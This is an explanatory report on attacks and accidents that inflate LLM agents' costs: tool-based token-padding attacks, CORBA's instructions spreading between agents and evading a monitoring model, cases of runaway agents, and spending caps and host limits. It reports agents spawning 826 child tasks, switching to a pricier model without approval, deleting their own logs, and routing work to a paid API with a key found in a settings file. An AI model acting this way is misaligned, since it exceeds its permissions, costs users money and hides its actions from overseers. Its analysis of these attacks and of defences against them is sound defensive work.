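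Across four families of models, the attack succeeded 77.25% of the time on average and raised resource use by 18.62%, an amplification factor of about 1.19. Such a small increase suits this attacker, who wants to keep using the agent for as long as possible, because it could easily pass for ordinary variation between sessions. The tool also stays within its permissions, which allow it to use the network and return text to the agent, so a security check for forbidden access would find none.

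### Instructions that spread between agents

A single harmful instruction can spread through a system whose agents send each other messages. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one agent an instruction to keep repeating itself and to pass the same instruction to its neighbours. Each agent that obeys the instruction stops doing useful work and passes it on, until every agent it can reach may be stuck.

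In systems of ten agents that shared all their messages, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of the agents, depending on the model and the software. An older, simpler instruction to repeat an action and ask others to do the same blocked 31% to 64%, so the new attack was not always much better. With GPT-3.5 in one five-agent system, the new attack was clearly worse, blocking 22% of the agents while the simpler instruction blocked 74%. Its advantage was more consistent when agents could talk only to certain neighbours, where it blocked 57% to 98%, compared with 32% to 82% for the simpler instruction.

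A blocked system doesn't return the right answer, so its owner would soon notice the problem, but a safety test based on message content might miss it. When the researchers added a language model to monitor the agents for dangerous content, it intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. A perplexity check did no better, with one detector giving the attack a score of 1.95 and normal messages 1.93. The researchers counted blocked agents but did not measure tokens or money, so the cost of such an outbreak is unknown. The commercial models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

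## How much is wasted when nobody is attacking?

A model can spend thousands of tokens on an easy question because its training rewarded long answers, and an agent can repeat a failing step until somebody stops it. The extra reasoning usually costs cents per question, but runaway agents have cost people thousands of dollars in a day.

### Why training favours long answers

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every reply a score, so that if two replies have scores *a* and *b*, people prefer the first with probability

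1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If people choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the reward model fits those choices best by scoring the longer reply about 0.41 points higher. Developers then train the chat model to score well, and writing more raises the score on almost any request. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried a reward that measured only length, and it reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training.

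Reasoning models also train on problems with checkable answers. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, however many tokens the model used. Extra reasoning is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer at all. A customer who pays *b* per token and values a right answer at *V* should want *n* extra tokens only if

*V* × (increase in the chance of a right answer) > *n* × *b*

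At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, 5,000 extra tokens cost 20 cents. If they raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 90.5%, they are worth buying only when a right answer is worth more than $40. A reward for correctness alone favours the extra tokens no matter how little a right answer is worth.

Some training methods have also encouraged length by accident. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such a flaw in GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to a problem, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the resulting correction by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets ten times as much penalty per token as an equally wrong one of 10,000, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Developers can drop the division or penalize token use,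 but the leading companies publish little about the rewards they use.

### Long reasoning about easy questions

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to add 2 and 3, or about 20 times as many. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, worked out the answer 13 times in a single reply. On sets of maths problems, the first solution in a reply was already right in more than 92% of cases, so most of the later ones added nothing.

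A thousand unnecessary tokens cost 4 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, which hardly matters to one customer. But a company that answers a million easy questions a day would lose $40,000 daily if each answer wasted that many tokens.

Some newer models seem to waste less. In the Chatter Attack experiments' runs without an attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used on average about a quarter as many tokens on grade-school maths as the older QwQ-32b, and its longest replies were on harder tasks. That is only one model, though, and an occasional very long reply may not show up in an average.

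Unanswerable questions cause more waste. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary fact from problems, like asking how long a journey takes without giving the distance. Reasoning models wrote far longer replies to these questions, while models not specifically trained to reason tended to point out the missing fact and stop.

In the 2026 tests by Wang, Cao and colleagues, problems with a missing premise still made replies 2 to 12 times as long. A likely reason is that the problems used in training nearly always have an answer, so models are rarely trained to stop when a problem has none.

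### When the extra reasoning is worth paying for

Longer reasoning often improves accuracy. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Because both increased during the same training, this doesn't prove that the longer reasoning caused the improvement.

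Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly in *s1*. When their model was about to stop reasoning, they prevented it from stopping and added "Wait" so that it continued. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%. The method resembles an attack that suppresses the stop token, except that the answers improved. However, the gain amounts to only two of the competition's 30 questions.

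In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues studied 4,018 recorded attempts by software agents to fix real bugs. They scored each attempt by how much the agent reasoned to itself when it could have run something and looked at the result. Attempts with higher scores failed more often. Hard bugs might cause both the long reasoning and the failures, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that overthinking caused the failures.

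Their comparison of effort settings is more useful. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of 500 bugs at high effort for about $1,400, and 21% at low effort for about $400. High effort therefore cost about $25 for each additional bug fixed, which many companies would gladly pay. But when the researchers ran the low setting twice and kept whichever attempt had the lower overthinking score, they got 27.3% for about $800. That was most of the improvement for much less money, and nobody could have known this from the length of the high-effort runs.

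### Agents that wait, recheck and start again

Agents also waste tokens in ways that have little to do with reasoning. For example, an agent waiting for a long job to finish, such as a set of software tests, may check on it repeatedly, and the model rereads the whole session history with each check.

*Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a September 2026 analysis by the software company Relux Works, describes this kind of waste in Codex's goal mode, which keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal. The host restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn. It also required the agent to prove it was waiting by checking repeatedly, and only one of the available models had a tool for pausing.

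If an agent with a 300,000-token history checks every 30 seconds whether a job has finished, it uses 36 million input tokens in an hour to learn that one fact. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, those tokens cost $14.40 if they all come from the cache and $288 if none do.

In Relux Works' archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. On average, a goal-mode session used about 72 times as many input tokens as a session without it. Some of those tokens were surely useful, because people choose goal mode for long jobs. The archive comes from one company, so the proportion could be very different elsewhere.

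*Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes another kind of repetition. The user had asked for a fairly small change. The agent said what it would do, the host compressed the history to make room, and the agent then said much the same thing again. It sometimes redid work it had already finished, as one would expect if the compressed history no longer recorded that work clearly. The loop used up the user's weekly allowance.

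In *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, the agent kept improving a scanner that determined which files the task covered. Each improvement changed the list of files, so the agent checked every file again. The user, who was asleep, lost about $700 and most of a week's allowance. Each recheck had a reason, which makes this kind of loop harder to recognize than one that repeats the same phrase.

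A journalist at Semafor lost just under $500 when Codex kept reviewing the same data on a computer the journalist was using remotely. Because of a poor connection, the journalist hadn't been checking on the agent. Codex had written the prompt itself. Its later explanation was that the agent had taken the prompt "too literally", though a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence.

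### 826 tasks from one request

The largest of these losses began when a Codex user asked an agent to check a product's user interface. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), the user made the request on 10 July 2026 in an early test version of Codex, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort. The agent then created 826 child tasks, which are separate runs that each take on part of a job, and moved the work to a more capable and more expensive setting of GPT-5.6.

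Neither change needed the user's approval. The work spread from the interface to the login system, usage metering, security audits and preparations for release. The estimated cost was $78,000, or about $94 per child task.

The host didn't limit how many tasks one request could create or how many steps those tasks could take. The user had set no spending cap, and no alert went off. Cross doesn't say who eventually noticed. The agent had deleted most of its own logs, and the user recovered only basic information on about 2,550 older threads, so nobody can now reconstruct why the job grew.

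One group of 104 child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the whole $78,000 had been spent on that group, the price would have been 53 cents per million tokens, far below what OpenAI charges for new input to a leading model. If the token count and the $78,000 are both right, nearly all of those tokens must have been text the model reread from the cache.

Another Codex user found the same thing in their own logs. Their forum post, headed *GPT-5.6*, was about a session with 25,000 calls and no result. The user first described 9.31 billion tokens as billed, then corrected this because 97.9% of them were cached replay. Large token counts from agents can make a loss look many times bigger than it was.

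The $78,000 is an estimate, not a billed amount, and the account comes from a single news article. The case is plausible, but it involves the largest sum of the cases here and has the weakest evidence.

### One corrupted value

A financial-services company assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged entry in a field with no data), the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent tried to correct the problem, failed and kept trying. In less than an hour it made over 15,000 calls to paid services and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions.

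The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-consulting business. The news site Help Net Security covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). The details above follow Churchill's retelling, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), on the blog of a company that runs its own agents. The case is more credible than a forum post because Mandiant investigates security incidents professionally, but the company that was billed is anonymous and outsiders can't check the bill.

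The agent had no rule requiring it to stop after a certain number of failures and hand the record to a person, and no limit on its spending or call rate. Churchill argues that a broken record should have resulted in one stopped task. The retelling omits who noticed the loop and how.

The agent was probably making many calls at once, not just retrying one step with a single model. It made fifteen thousand calls in an hour, or more than four a second, while a leading model often takes several seconds to reply. The average call cost about $3.30, enough to buy more than 400,000 tokens of new input at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. The agent may have been sending very long histories, or the calls may have gone to some other expensive service. The way to prevent a repeat would depend on which of these happened.

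### Oversized servers for a hobby network

Most of the money in the third case went on rented servers, not tokens. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked its administrators for help joining. Lan Tian reproduces the message in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, because its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) would then expire.

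InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with equipment to distribute traffic between them, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits per second and keep going if something failed. The agent then applied its setup file repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the whole installation.

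DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scan. The extra speed was of little use because DN42 draws its IPv6 addresses from a block of 2¹²⁰, and trying them all at 20 gigabits per second would take more than 10²⁰ years. A scan has to start from a list of addresses that people actually use, and a small server can scan those.

The duplicates probably added more to the bill than the choice of server did. Machines of that type rent for roughly $2 an hour, so five of them cost about $260 a day. The bill was $6,531.30, about 1,300 times the $5 baseline, which is the members' guess.

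The agent had unrestricted access to the AWS account and could rent servers of any size and number without asking. DN42's members had noticed it on the first morning and worried about the scanning, but they couldn't see what it was spending. The operator learned of the spending when AWS charged their card, about a day into the scan, and then shut the agent down. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

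Lan Tian, a DN42 member, watched all this from outside. A later article by Cross, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (2026), wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the operator. Cross also reported the 826 tasks, so this error is another reason to treat that report with caution.

### An agent that switched to a paid account

A smaller loss is much better documented. A developer with the username dev112 gave ten Codex sessions a large set of images and videos to analyse and told each one to continue until its share was complete. The sessions ran on a flat-rate subscription. One session used up its allowance on 19 July and could have resumed for free on 25 July (dev112, 2026, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*). Instead of waiting, the agent wrote programs that sent the remaining work to OpenAI's pay-per-token service, using an access key from a settings file in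 the same folder.

OpenAI's billing export lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on that day, which cost about $453. The agent's programs also ran up charges on Google's Gemini. The month's OpenAI bill came to $812.47, although the developer had entered a $600 spending limit.

The paid calls didn't appear in Codex's own request log because separate programs had made them. The developer found the charges on the billing page. The subscription had a working stop, but no rule extended it to other ways of paying. The instructions prohibited some tools but didn't mention paid services.

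In this case, the developer lost money because the agent didn't ask whether the work was urgent before buying something that would have been free six days later. This doesn't quite fit the idea of waste, since the agent was doing the work it had been given and the tokens may all have been necessary. A test that compares tokens used with tokens needed could therefore miss the loss.

### How common are these losses?

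Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, because that requires both the number of sessions that went wrong and the total number of sessions, and only the companies that sell the models have anything close to both. Published cases are also a skewed sample, because people post about shocking bills but ignore mildly high ones, and large companies have good reason to keep embarrassing losses quiet. Codex appears in most of the cases here, but that could be because it has many users and an active forum.

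Surveys don't yet show how much is wasted. Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most companies using agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third had direct financial losses, but it is unclear from Cross's wording whether this means companies or incidents. An "incident" could also be a data leak or a deleted file, so we can learn little from the report about wasted computing.

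Routine waste may cost more in total than rare disasters. Suppose that one session in 100,000 runs out of control and loses $5,000, which averages 5 cents per session. If every ordinary session wastes 10 cents on rereading and unnecessary reasoning, the routine waste is twice as large, though it is unlikely to be reported. These figures are invented, and the real ones could easily reverse the result.

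High spending isn't a reliable sign of trouble either. Cross reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, and that the top tenth used more than $7,000 at standard prices. A day of work at that higher level costs more than the DN42 bill and may still be worth it.

### Deliberate attacks outside research

The well-documented cases of criminals running up huge AI bills are thefts. In *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, Sugue (2026) reports that investigators from Mandiant and Google found fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to models. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was billed $14,000 for one day. For these thieves, the victim's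 bill is a side effect. Inflating a bill out of malice earns the attacker nothing, which may be why such attacks are hard to find.

These attacks would also be hard to recognize, because a victim who saw a high bill and a completed task might blame the model or never investigate. Some security companies add to the confusion by now using "denial of wallet" for accidents too. Cross quotes Forcepoint using the term for a single legitimate-looking request that sets off hundreds of further operations.

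Of these cases, the DN42 one came closest to a deliberate attack. Once members realized the agent was unsupervised, some began to play with it, partly as a joke. Lan Tian's account has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and on trying "tarpits", which are meant to trap automated readers in endless useless text. How much this added to the bill is unknown, and the duplicated servers probably cost far more. The members had no access to the operator's account, but they didn't need it because the agent was reading what they wrote.

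## Do spending limits and filters work?

Among these cases, runaway agents are mostly a billing problem that a spending cap would solve. A hard cap of $500 per job would have prevented nearly all the losses in the three largest accidents in the previous section.

But an agent can still waste any amount up to the spending cap, and if a useful job needs more than the cap allows, the customer pays for an unfinished job.

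### Four kinds of control

| Control | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The text that goes into the model | The cost of processing and answering that text |
| Limit on one reply | The tokens the model writes in one call | The number of calls and the input to each one |
| Limit on a session | The calls, tokens, time or money in one run | Waste below the limit, and losses spread over many sessions |
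| Account limit | A project's or company's spending, usually over a month | Which session spent the money, and whether the work was worth it |

An input filter can catch the gibberish in an Engorgio prompt, but Zhou and colleagues' tool attack got past one because it used ordinary English. Hosts can also restrict an agent to approved tools and check that each result matches the tool's specified format. Zhang and colleagues, who studied agents' bills, point out that a padded result can pass both checks and still be relevant to the task. One of their attacks also changes the layout and length of its padding every time to get past filters that look for repeated text. A filter could reject long results, but it would also reject many legitimate ones.

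A token limit on a single reply is dependable because the model stops when it reaches the maximum, but the limit has to be high enough for difficult work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort settings, which allows $2.56 of output per call at Claude Fable 5.2's price. An agent can make hundreds of calls, and the limit doesn't cover the history that the host resends with each call.

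Session limits fit agents better, but some of them are only advisory. With a task budget, the developer tells Claude how many tokens it has for a whole task, and a countdown helps it stay within that number. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The countdown also counts each piece of text only once, even if the host resends it repeatedly. In the earlier example of a 20-call session, it would count 19,000 tokens of tool results, while the customer would pay for 230,000 input tokens. A malicious tool that misleads the model into taking extra steps might also mislead it into exceeding its budget.

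Several agent products do have hard session limits, with gaps:

- **Claude Code:** According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, users can cap the dollars or turns in a run, but only when Claude Code runs non-interactively. There is no turn limit by default. The dollar cap relies on the program's own cost estimate, and spending can exceed it. It does include child tasks, and the agent can't start more of them after reaching the cap.
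- **Claude Managed Agents:** Anthropic lets developers put a dollar cap on a session in this hosted service, but only when they create the session.
- **AgentCore:** AWS's *Harness operations* describes limits on steps, running time and tokens. One example allows 50 steps and 30 minutes.
- **Docker's agent:** Docker applies a cost ceiling to each session, but the count returns to zero if the server restarts, even when the user resumes an old conversation.

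None of these would stop an attack like LeechHijack, which raised resource use by only about 19%.

### Alerts, top-ups and slow caps

An account limit can cover spending that a session limit misses, such as calls made by separate programs that an agent wrote. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes an alert, which sends a notification but lets requests continue, and a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. An alert is useful only if somebody reads it in time. One of the agents in the previous section spent $700 while its user slept, and another spent $50,000 in less than an hour.

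OpenAI launched its current hard limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Before that, users had complained in a thread on the company's forum, *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, that an earlier hard cut-off had become an alert. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. This may explain why the developer whose agent switched to a paid account on 19 July received a bill well above the $600 limit they had entered.

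Automatic top-ups can also keep prepaid credit from acting as a cap. If a customer buys $100 of credit, spending normally stops when it runs out, but with automatic top-ups the provider charges the customer again and the agent continues. Customers on Anthropic's team plans set the top-up and the monthly spending limit separately. If each top-up is $100 and the monthly limit is $2,000, a runaway agent can trigger 20 payments before it has to stop.

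Even a hard cap takes time to act, because the provider has to add up the charges first. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a delay of about ten minutes for project caps and states that customers must pay any charges over the cap. An agent spending $50,000 an hour would spend more than $8,000 in that time.

Some caps cover less than a customer might expect. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap applies to one service in one project. The cap blocks new requests but doesn't stop rented servers or storage already running, so a cap like this would not have shut down the duplicate servers in the DN42 case. *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, an article on AWS's re:Post site, warns that alerts don't stop spending on AWS's model service and that customers need a separate control to enforce a limit.

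Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists default monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. The runaway agents in the previous section each spent less than the highest cap. Customers can set lower limits, but a limit on the default workspace may not count some use of Claude Code and Managed Agents, while the organization-wide limit does.

Anthropic also limits tokens per minute and how quickly a customer's use can grow. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can use up to 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2. That many tokens cost about $8, so an agent running at full speed would reach the $500 cap in about an hour. On the highest tier, the tokens allowed each minute would cost $64. The per-minute limits don't count text the model reads from the cache, which was most of the input in the coding sessions described earlier.

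When an organization reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic pauses its access until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. If an attacker uses up the allowance on the second day, the company could lose its service for four weeks. Smaller limits contain this damage better:

- Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily, weekly and monthly caps for individual developers.
- Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace.
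- GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* explains that budgets for individual users always block further requests. For the budget of a group of users, an administrator has to turn that behaviour on.

### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues argue that the host is the best place for these controls because it has access to the task and the budget and determines whether to call the model again. They propose that before each call, the host check the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the money spent so far.

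The growth rule is the least familiar. If *p*₁ is the number of tokens in the first prompt and Δ is the number added since the last call, the host stops the run when

Δ > *A*, or when both Δ > 2,000 and Δ/*p*₁ > *r*

The first condition catches any very large addition. The second catches additions that are large for that session, and the 2,000-token minimum prevents false alarms over small results. The researchers tested three settings.

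| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth between calls (*A*) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to first prompt (*r*) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
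| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Suppose a tool returns 7,000 tokens under the moderate setting. If the first prompt had 2,000 tokens, the host stops the run, because the tool's output is 3.5 times as long as the prompt. If the first prompt had 10,000 tokens, the run continues.

The researchers applied the limits to recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks. All three settings stopped every attack. The growth rule had the largest effect. Without it, five of the six attack types continued until the fourth, fifth or sixth turn, instead of stopping at the second or third, and 4 to 15 times as much of the attack got through.

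A recorded attack can't adapt to a defence, so this test favours the defender. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built seven sequences of token counts, most of them designed to stay under the growth rule. One added 9,999 tokens at a time, one less than the moderate setting allows. Together, the four limits stopped all seven, at a cost of at most 10.5 cents each.

That loss is small, but it is about seven times the median cost of an ordinary session in the study. If an attacker controlled a tool that a company used in 10,000 sessions a day, the company could lose about $900 a day without any session going far over its limit.

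In live sessions, the limits also stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next call to the model. The provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large. In a separate test with a Mistral model, the host blocked all 10 attacks and completed all 20 ordinary four-step tasks.

### How often the limits stop honest work

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran 210 ordinary tasks with each of five models, for a total of 1,050 runs. The moderate growth rule would have stopped only two of these runs. Both had very short first prompts, so a normal tool result looked large by comparison. Counting every first prompt as at least a set minimum length removed both false alarms but let slightly more of each attack through.

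A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt stopped the attacks and caused no false alarms, but it acted later than the adjusted growth rule and let through 26% of the attack usage, compared with 5%. A developer who wants something simple could reasonably choose the ceiling.

These results cover only the growth rule, in runs of at most eight turns. The limit on tool calls did much worse on longer work. Its moderate setting allows only five consecutive turns with tool calls, so it inevitably interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks in a test of workflows with 8 to 12 steps.

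The researchers then changed the rule to let a long run continue unless its prompt was growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, but the researchers had used those same tasks to design it, and the spending cap still stopped seven of them. The four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In a later test on 12 different workflows, with a more flexible spending cap, the limits interrupted none and the agent completed nine.

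Coding agents would need much higher limits. In the ten weeks of Claude Code use that Vartziotis and colleagues analysed, the average call late in a session carried 372,000 tokens of earlier text. Even the relaxed setting would have stopped those sessions. If a developer raises the limits, an attacker can spend more before reaching them.

### Releasing money as the work progresses

A budget could instead grow as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 tasks with ten milestones each. They compared a fixed budget of 10 cents with one that started at 10 cents and rose to 13 cents after seven milestones and 16 cents after all ten. The host checked each milestone itself, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the limit just by claiming progress.

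| | Fixed budget | Budget tied to milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible budget | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The second policy looks much better, but it also allowed more spending. A fixed budget of 16 cents might have worked just as well. All nine interrupted tasks had reached nine of their ten milestones, so a few more cents might have been enough to finish them.

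The order of the runs may also have affected the result. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed budget came first. When it came second, the agent read more of its input from the cache, which made the work cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of checking milestones from these differences.

The test does show how a tight cap can waste money. The total cost divided by the number of completed tasks was about 18 cents under the fixed budget and 12 cents under the larger one. The fixed budget reduced the average bill but made each completed task more expensive, because the customer also paid for nine tasks that stopped just before the end.

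Milestones are also hard to define for many jobs. A host can check whether an agent has processed ten files, but it can't easily check whether the agent is halfway to finding a bug. If the host accepts weak evidence of progress, a malicious tool could supply it.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing history

Resending less of the history can also reduce the cost. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies in 144 planned sessions with two models, one on Groq and one on Mistral. The host kept every earlier tool result in full, replaced each one with a short marker, or replaced each one with a summary of its facts. A fixed program produced the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

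In half of the sessions, each new result repeated the facts from earlier ones, so the agent could safely delete the old results. On Groq, keeping everything cost 22% more than deletion and 21% more than compression. On Mistral, it cost 36% more than deletion and 30% more than compression. These figures include cache discounts.

In the other sessions, each result contained a fact that the agent needed later. With deletion, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 12 tasks on each model. With compression into summaries, it succeeded in 11 of 12 on Groq and 10 of 12 on Mistral. Summaries therefore gave most of the savings of deletion and usually kept the information the agent needed.

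The tasks were well suited to compression, though. They had three tool steps and simple goals, such as adding numbers or sorting items, so a program could identify the facts that mattered. Identifying them is much harder in a web page or an error log, where a line that looks irrelevant may be the answer. Longer sessions also have more cached text to lose when the host edits the history. In the coding test described earlier, keeping only the ten latest results roughly doubled the cost when cached text was cheap.

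Compression doesn't limit how many more calls an agent makes, either. A short summary can still include a request for the next page, so the researchers combine compression with the four limits.

### Do tool servers have safeguards?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of safeguard in the public code of MCP tool servers and related connection software. They picked 100 repositories at random and read all the code in the 95 that were still available. Only 17 had any of the safeguards. Nine limited repeated steps or calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text and only one limited cost. Some repositories had more than one kind, but none had all four.

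The full audit's 18% is a better estimate of the share of repositories with safeguards than the 1.9% from a quicker scan of 3,830 repositories. The scan covered only some of each repository's files and missed safeguards in 16 of the 17 repositories where the audit found them. Because the audit's sample was small, the true share could be between about 12% and 27%. Some operators may also set limits when they install the software, which would not show up in the public code.

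This audit is weak evidence of how well agents resist attack. A safeguard in an honest tool server can stop an accidental loop, but an attacker who controls a server can remove its safeguards. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, who replied that the host is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model. That division of work is reasonable, but it means every host developer has to add the limits. A similar audit of hosts would be more informative.

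### Teaching models to stop sooner

Developers can also reduce waste by making models write less. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource threats describes methods that work at three stages.

During training, developers can tell a model its token budget and reward it for staying within that limit. They can also penalize repeated text, which makes endless loops less likely. While the model is writing, software can end the reasoning once the model's confidence in its answer is high enough, or interrupt it when the model's internal activity begins to repeat. The surrounding system can also give easy questions a smaller budget, or use a separate monitor to end unnecessary reasoning.

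These methods can reduce routine waste, which a cap set above the normal cost would not do. Most require control of the model or the software that runs it, so customers of a commercial service have to rely on the provider, which may earn less if replies get shorter.

These methods are less reliable against attacks. According to the survey, most work on overthinking aims to make ordinary use more efficient, and few methods specifically defend against someone trying to raise the cost. A method can halve the average reply length and still allow a few very long replies. Shortening each step also doesn't stop an attack from adding more steps, which is why Lee and colleagues' looping tools still worked against NoWait.

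The survey describes one defence against attacks, PD³F, which manages the order in which a server handles requests and makes the stop token, which ends a reply, more likely in suspiciously long replies. This addresses attacks that suppress the stop token, but not a tool that requests another call after each reply has ended normally. Budgets based on difficulty could even help an attacker, since a decoy problem or a question with a missing premise may seem to need more thought.

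## Why do safety evaluations miss these harms?

Spending limits and filters only help once an agent is running. A developer who wants to know in advance whether a model is easy to drain might look at its results on standard safety tests. The best-known ones are content-focused evaluations, which pass or fail a model based on what its output says or whether it carried out a forbidden request, so they would give a cheap run and a very expensive one the same score.

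### One expensive run, four tests

If a user asked for a weather forecast under the tool attack that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the agent would write 81,830 tokens instead of 260 and then give the right forecast, assuming the token counts match the averages for Llama-3.3-70B. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, those tokens would cost $3.27 instead of 1 cent. A company with 10,000 such requests a day would pay about $32,700 a day instead of $104.

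Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing malware, to measure how often an attack gets a model to comply. The attack success rate is

(1/*N*) × Σᵢ *c*(*f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *x*ᵢ is one of *N* attack prompts, *f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply when it may write *t* tokens, and *y* is the behaviour the attacker wants. The classifier *c* returns 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A weather forecast matches none of the 510 behaviours, so *c* returns 0 and the model passes.

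The formula could have captured the cost of long outputs through *t*, the number of tokens a model may write, but *t* is set in advance rather than measured. Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 to make studies easier to compare, having found that changing it could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. This limit also prevents the harm from occurring, since a model that may write only 512 tokens can't write 81,830. The researchers also checked that their classifier would ignore random harmless paragraphs. That check makes sense in a test for harmful content, but a classifier that flagged pages of pointless filler would have done badly on it.

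StrongREJECT, which comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), uses a language model as a judge. The judge decides whether a reply refuses a forbidden request, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

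A high score means that the model complied. If the judge scored a reply to a weather question, which doesn't belong in this test, it would probably give a clear forecast the maximum of 1, however many tokens it took. In the 2025 study, the judge received only the prompt and the final reply, not the reasoning, so it couldn't have estimated even roughly how many tokens the model used. Researchers still use the rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reprinted in October 2026.

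InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, come closer because they test agents whose tools return text containing an attacker's instructions. InjecAgent combines 17 ordinary user requests with 62 attacks, making 1,054 cases. Of the attacks, 30 try to make the agent do something harmful and 32 try to steal data. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool calls the attacker wanted. In the weather example, the agent calls only the tool the user needed, so InjecAgent would not record a successful attack. The number and length of the calls would show the waste, but the score depends only on which tools the agent used.

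AgentDojo has 629 attack cases and runs the agent through whole tasks in simulated settings, such as a bank. A program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The weather agent would pass both checks, because the forecast is right and no money or data has gone to the wrong place. AgentDojo would be the easiest of the four to fix, because each run leaves a record of the agent's messages and tool calls. A tester could count the tokens in that record or make "use 50,000 tokens" one of the attacker's goals.

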